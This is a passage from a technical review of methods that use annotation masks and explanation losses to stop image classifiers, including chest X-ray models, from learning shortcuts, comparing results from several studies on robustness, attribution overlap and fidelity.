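cross-entropy + λ × length of [h(full image) − h(masked image)],

where h is the list of activations near the end of the network. The loss is low when shuffling the pixels outside the mask makes little difference to these activations.

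The first experiment used 500 simple training pictures, each containing one cross or two. A small box appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. In the test pictures the corners were reversed, and the ordinary network had an AUC of 0 because it ranked every picture by the box. All five methods reduced this reliance on the box, although training with the two gradient penalties was unstable and never reached the best performance. Runs with more attribution on the crosses generally had a higher AUC. Masked training was an exception. It generalised well, but its maps still highlighted the box.

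The other two tests used real X-rays. In one, the model had to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital data set and 10% from another, and in the test images these proportions were reversed. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the other test, the model had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was the beam's direction instead of the hospital. The masks were boxes that radiologists had drawn around the signs of disease.

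The table gives the test AUC and the overlap between the attribution map and the mask, averaged over 10 random seeds. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The gradient columns use the input gradient. The occlusion columns serve as a separate check, since no method was trained on occlusion maps.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: gradient overlap | Heart: occlusion overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: gradient overlap | Pneumonia: occlusion overlap |
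|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2017 loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

On the heart task, GradMask and ActDiff improved overlap and AUC, but masked training had the highest AUC with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the highest AUC although its overlap fell. GradMask had the most gradient overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Across individual runs on the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues did not find the positive relationship between overlap and AUC that they found on the crosses.

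GradMask still improved the result on pneumonia, raising the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49. The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means that it mostly ranked patients the wrong way round, because it followed the beam's direction. An AUC of 0.49 is close to chance, as one would expect if the network trained with GradMask stopped following the beam's direction but did not learn to recognise pneumonia. That network's occlusion overlap was no different from the ordinary network's.

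When neither the hospital nor the direction predicted the disease, the masks hardly helped. On the heart task, GradMask raised the gradient overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. On the pneumonia task, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76 and masked training only 0.50. The boxes may have removed context that the network needed, or the network may have performed poorly on complete images because it was trained only on images with shuffled surroundings.

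Viviano and colleagues suggest that attributions can stay outside the mask because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter it learned inside the mask can also respond to something similar outside. The mask may also contain a confounder.

Some of the published settings weaken the comparison. On both shifted tasks, the search for good settings selected a λ of 0.0001 for the 2017 loss, the lowest value allowed, so these results are weak evidence of how that loss performs at a useful strength. A second search for ActDiff, over a wider range, gave an AUC of 0.71 on pneumonia with a λ of less than one trillionth. A penalty that small can hardly have affected training. The gain may instead come from the learning rate, the size of the training steps, which was almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training. The results therefore show that overlap is a poor predictor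 of generalisation, but not that ActDiff makes good use of masks.

### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

In a study presented in 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues had more control over the shortcut. They placed pictures of clothing from ten classes on photographs of animals and vehicles, varying each item's size, angle and position. The task was to recognise the item, and its exact outline served as the annotation. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background that matched the class, or a colour tint over the whole picture.

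The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. One test set kept the same percentage. In another, the shortcut was random, so it matched the class 10% of the time. As the training percentage rose, ordinary networks did better on the first test set and worse on the second, which confirmed that they had learned the shortcut.

The team trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, testing the four VisFIS objectives one at a time. The sufficiency objective used training images altered to show only the item, and the uncertainty objective used images with the item hidden. The two explanation losses, invariance and alignment, compared input gradients with the outline.

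Dembinsky and colleagues measured four outcomes separately. Robustness is accuracy on the pictures with random shortcuts. For reliance, they calculated

preference = accuracy with only the item visible − accuracy with only the shortcut visible.

A network that is right 60% of the time with only the item and 90% with only the shortcut has a preference of −30 points. Plausibility is mainly the share of the attribution that lies inside the item. Fidelity, their word for faithfulness, is how well the attribution map's ranking of pixels predicts which pixels change the network's answer when altered. They calculated both with six attribution methods.

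The table summarises the results for the convolutional network. The transformer was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve, but the pattern was similar.

| Objective | Robustness | Reliance | Plausibility | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clearest gains, for squares and strongly matched backgrounds | Most reliable shift towards the item | Modest gains | Often lower |
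| Uncertainty | Rarely better | Sometimes less use of the shortcut, but often less of the item too | No consistent gain | No consistent gain |
| Invariance and alignment | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent shifts | Largest gains | Higher in some settings, mainly for gradient-based maps |

On average, the two explanation losses raised the share of attribution inside the item by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. When the match between shortcut and class was weak or absent, no objective helped much, because models relied little on the shortcut.

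Plausibility also improved most when measured with attribution methods related to the one in the loss. The gains appeared with three gradient-based methods and were weaker and less consistent with occlusion, LIME and SHAP. This resembles the result for text, where fitting one attribution could leave the others almost unchanged.

The formulas suggest two reasons why the maps improved more than the behaviour. First, both explanation losses divide each map by its total, so they constrain only the relative sizes of the slopes. For example, if the slopes add up to 6 on the square and 6 on the item, and those on the item grow to 18, the share outside the item falls from 50% to 25% even though the slopes on the square have not changed. Second, the input gradient can be small at each of the square's ten colours while the answer still depends on the colour, as in the earlier example of the curved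 model.

The reliance test somewhat favours sufficiency, because the test uses pictures that show only the item and sufficiency trains on similar pictures. Ying and colleagues had already found that training on partly hidden pictures improves such scores even without annotations. Accuracy with random shortcuts is better evidence because those pictures are complete, and sufficiency also did best on that measure when the shortcut was a square or a strongly matched background.

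Combining all four objectives helped with some squares, but it often lost the strongest effects of the individual objectives and lowered accuracy more when the shortcut still worked.

### Shortcuts that a mask cannot separate

Sufficiency was much less effective against the colour tint. Hiding everything outside the item removes a square in the corner and most of a background, but the tint also covers the item. When a picture shows only a reddish coat, the network can still identify the class from the red, so training on that picture does not discourage it from using colour.

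An explanation loss has the same problem. The colour of each pixel in the coat is a mixture of the coat's own brightness and the tint. A network could find the tint by averaging the colour over the coat, and ignore the coat's shape. All the attribution would then lie inside the outline and the invariance loss would be 0, although the network relied entirely on the shortcut. The mask marks where the evidence should come from, but the shortcut is in the same place as the intended evidence.

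In chest X-rays, the cues that identify the hospital are spread across much of the image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the published version of the study by Zech and colleagues, divided images into 49 regions and tested how well each one identified the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions could each identify it alone with at least 95% certainty. A mask that excluded the metal token, or even everything outside the lungs, could therefore leave much of the shortcut available.

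Rieger and colleagues avoided using regions by penalising the contribution of single pixels. *Concept Distillation* (2023) uses the same rule for coloured digits, but notes that such rules are hard to find for more complex biases. Training on pictures with random tints, as in perturbation training, would be more direct, but it also requires someone to know that the tint is the problem.

### Why fidelity can fall when behaviour improves

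Fidelity fell in some of the cases where behaviour improved most. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency raised accuracy with random shortcuts and the preference for the item, but lowered fidelity for all six attribution methods.

The measure of fidelity helps to explain this. The test alters the pixels in n steps, once starting with those that the map ranks highest and once with those it ranks lowest. After each step it records whether the network still gives its original answer. The score is

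Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³,

where Mᵢ is 1 if the answer survives step i of the run that starts with the highest-ranked pixels, and Lᵢ is 1 if it survives step i of the other run. The cubed factor gives most of the weight to the first steps. A high score means that the answer changes quickly when the top-ranked pixels go and slowly when the bottom-ranked ones go.

This example uses an invented picture with four regions: a coloured square, a coat's sleeve, the coat's body and an empty background. Each step hides one region. The table compares three networks.

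| The network keeps its answer if it sees | Order of regions in the map | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| The square | Square, sleeve, body, background | 1.55 |
| At least two of the square, sleeve and body | Sleeve, body, square, background | 0.42 |
| The square and at least one part of the coat | Sleeve, body, background, square | −1 |

The first network relies completely on the shortcut and its map shows this, so it gets the highest score. The second no longer needs the square. Its map correctly ranks the three useful regions above the background, but its score is much lower because hiding any one of them does not change the answer. The score can therefore fall simply because a network has gone from relying on one cue to relying on several.

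The third network shows the other possibility, that the map has changed more than the network's behaviour. The map ranks the square as least important, but the network still relies on it, so the answer changes as soon as the test hides the lowest-ranked region. Dembinsky and colleagues favour this explanation for the convolutional network trained with all four objectives on strongly matched squares. Its accuracy with random shortcuts, preference for the item and plausibility all improved, but its fidelity fell.

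The score alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. A map that correctly shows a model relying on a shortcut also scores well, so high fidelity is not evidence that the model uses the right features. Ying and colleagues found a related problem with two other measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Models that did better on one generally did worse on the other, and training with annotations mostly improved one at the expense of the other instead of improving both.

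### How the choice of λ affects the verdict

For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ between 0.05 and 1. For their main results, they chose the value with the highest accuracy on the test pictures with random shortcuts, and they reported the accuracy on those same pictures. The best of five noisy results tends to be slightly too high, so part of a gain as small as 1.6 points may be due to chance. Choosing λ this way also favours robustness over the other outcomes, yet the explanation losses still achieved little robustness.

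When the team instead chose λ for its effect on reliance, plausibility or fidelity, the objective that appeared best could change, and improving the chosen outcome did not reliably improve the others. Invariance and alignment remained the strongest objectives for plausibility under either selection method. A study that chooses λ to improve one outcome and reports only that outcome can therefore mislead readers about what the method achieves.

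The range of λ may also have been too narrow. The invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, whereas Ross and colleagues had recommended keeping the two terms roughly equal, to within a factor of ten. Dembinsky and colleagues consider their range sufficient because small values already changed the attributions and larger ones changed them little further. But the model's behaviour could still change at larger values even if its attributions do not.

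In practice, people may have no data in which the shortcut fails. Viviano and colleagues tested this situation by giving their validation images the same link between hospital and disease as the training images. They could no longer use these images to find a good λ, so they set it to 1 for every method. The table gives the AUC over five seeds.

| Training | Heart, validation | Heart, test | Pneumonia, validation | Pneumonia, test |
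|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 2017 loss | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Masked | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

On pneumonia, every method did worse than guessing on the test images. Masked training did best on the test images in both tasks but worst on the validation images, so choosing a method by ordinary validation would have ruled it out. ActDiff's AUC on pneumonia fell from 0.68 in the main experiment to 0.33, although its λ had only changed from 1.6 to 1. The main experiment had also used shifted validation images to choose a checkpoint, which may account for much of the difference.

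Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital. Researchers don't need to know exactly how the two environments differ, as long as the shortcut is likely to be different.

### Limits, and results with another attribution

Dembinsky and colleagues constructed their pictures artificially, so each shortcut was simple and the outline of the item was exact. Natural shortcuts can be subtler, and human masks are less accurate. When they combined all four objectives, they reused the λ values that had worked best for each objective alone, so a joint search might have found better values.

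They also fitted only input gradients, and another attribution might change behaviour more. The best evidence for this comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score of a class and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

relevance of input j = Σₖ (wⱼₖ × aⱼ / zₖ) × relevance of unit k.

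Here aⱼ is the activity of input j, wⱼₖ is the weight that connects it to unit k, and zₖ is the total input to that unit. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a total of 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the unit's relevance. A small constant added to zₖ prevents division by zero and reduces noise.

ISNet is trained with an explanation loss that penalises relevance in the background. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, artificial background shortcuts did not influence its decisions in three tests. It also had the best out-of-distribution results of the models compared on X-rays of COVID-19 and tuberculosis. An alternative that removed the background before classifying the image also resisted the artificial shortcuts, but it generalised less well than ISNet on tuberculosis.

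Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, describe a weakness that may also affect other explanation losses. A hospital tag can favour a diagnosis of COVID-19 by lowering the scores of the other classes, and in that case it does not appear in the map for the COVID-19 score. The original ISNet therefore penalised a separate map for every class, which made training slow when there were many classes. One of the faster versions uses a single map of

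ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability of the class with the lowest score. This quantity depends on the scores of all the classes, so a tag that lowers any of them can affect the map. Dembinsky and colleagues fitted only the map for the correct class, so their losses may have missed part of what the shortcuts did.

The ISNet results do not contradict the finding about colour, because they concern shortcuts in the background, which a mask can separate from the object. If a scanner leaves traces inside the lungs, removing the relevance outside the lungs will not stop the model from using those traces.

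### Why alignment helped more in VisFIS

In Ying and colleagues' study, the alignment loss alone raised out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI by 4.8 points, three times the largest average gain from an explanation loss on the clothing pictures. Several differences between the two studies could explain the larger gain.

One is how much information the annotation adds to the labels. In CLEVR-XAI, the relevant objects depend on the question, so the same picture can have different masks. The masks help the model learn which objects a phrase such as "the cube behind the red ball" refers to, while the correct answer alone gives only weak evidence of this. Each clothing picture contains one item, and its outline adds little to what a network can learn from the class labels.

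The inputs also differ. The VisFIS loss compared one score per detected region with one human score. The clothing networks worked on pixels, where gradients are noisier and the network must first learn to tell the item from its background. Ying and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to models that work on pixels.

The tests also broke different shortcuts. In CLEVR-XAI, the answer frequencies changed, so the shortcut was mainly in the wording of the questions. Any training that helps the model use the relevant objects better can help there, even if the model does not learn to ignore a particular part of the picture. The clothing test, however, required the network to stop following a visual cue that could contradict the item.

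The attribution method also differed. The complete VisFIS method fits plain input gradients, as did Dembinsky and colleagues, but the 4.8-point gain came from alignment using expected gradients. On familiar validation questions, alignment reached 71.8% accuracy with expected gradients and 71.0% with plain ones. The difference is small, and there is no such comparison for out-of-distribution questions.

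The VisFIS gain is also not clear evidence that the model relies less on irrelevant regions. With the alignment loss alone, accuracy on pictures showing only the relevant objects rose from 48.8% to 61.2%. But the model's average confidence on pictures showing only irrelevant objects rose too, from 55.2% to 64.2%, when it should have fallen because the relevant objects were missing.

The two studies also had different starting points. UpDn did poorly on the out-of-distribution questions, which left much room for improvement, and even the complete VisFIS method improved the stronger LXMERT far less. Because the studies differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.
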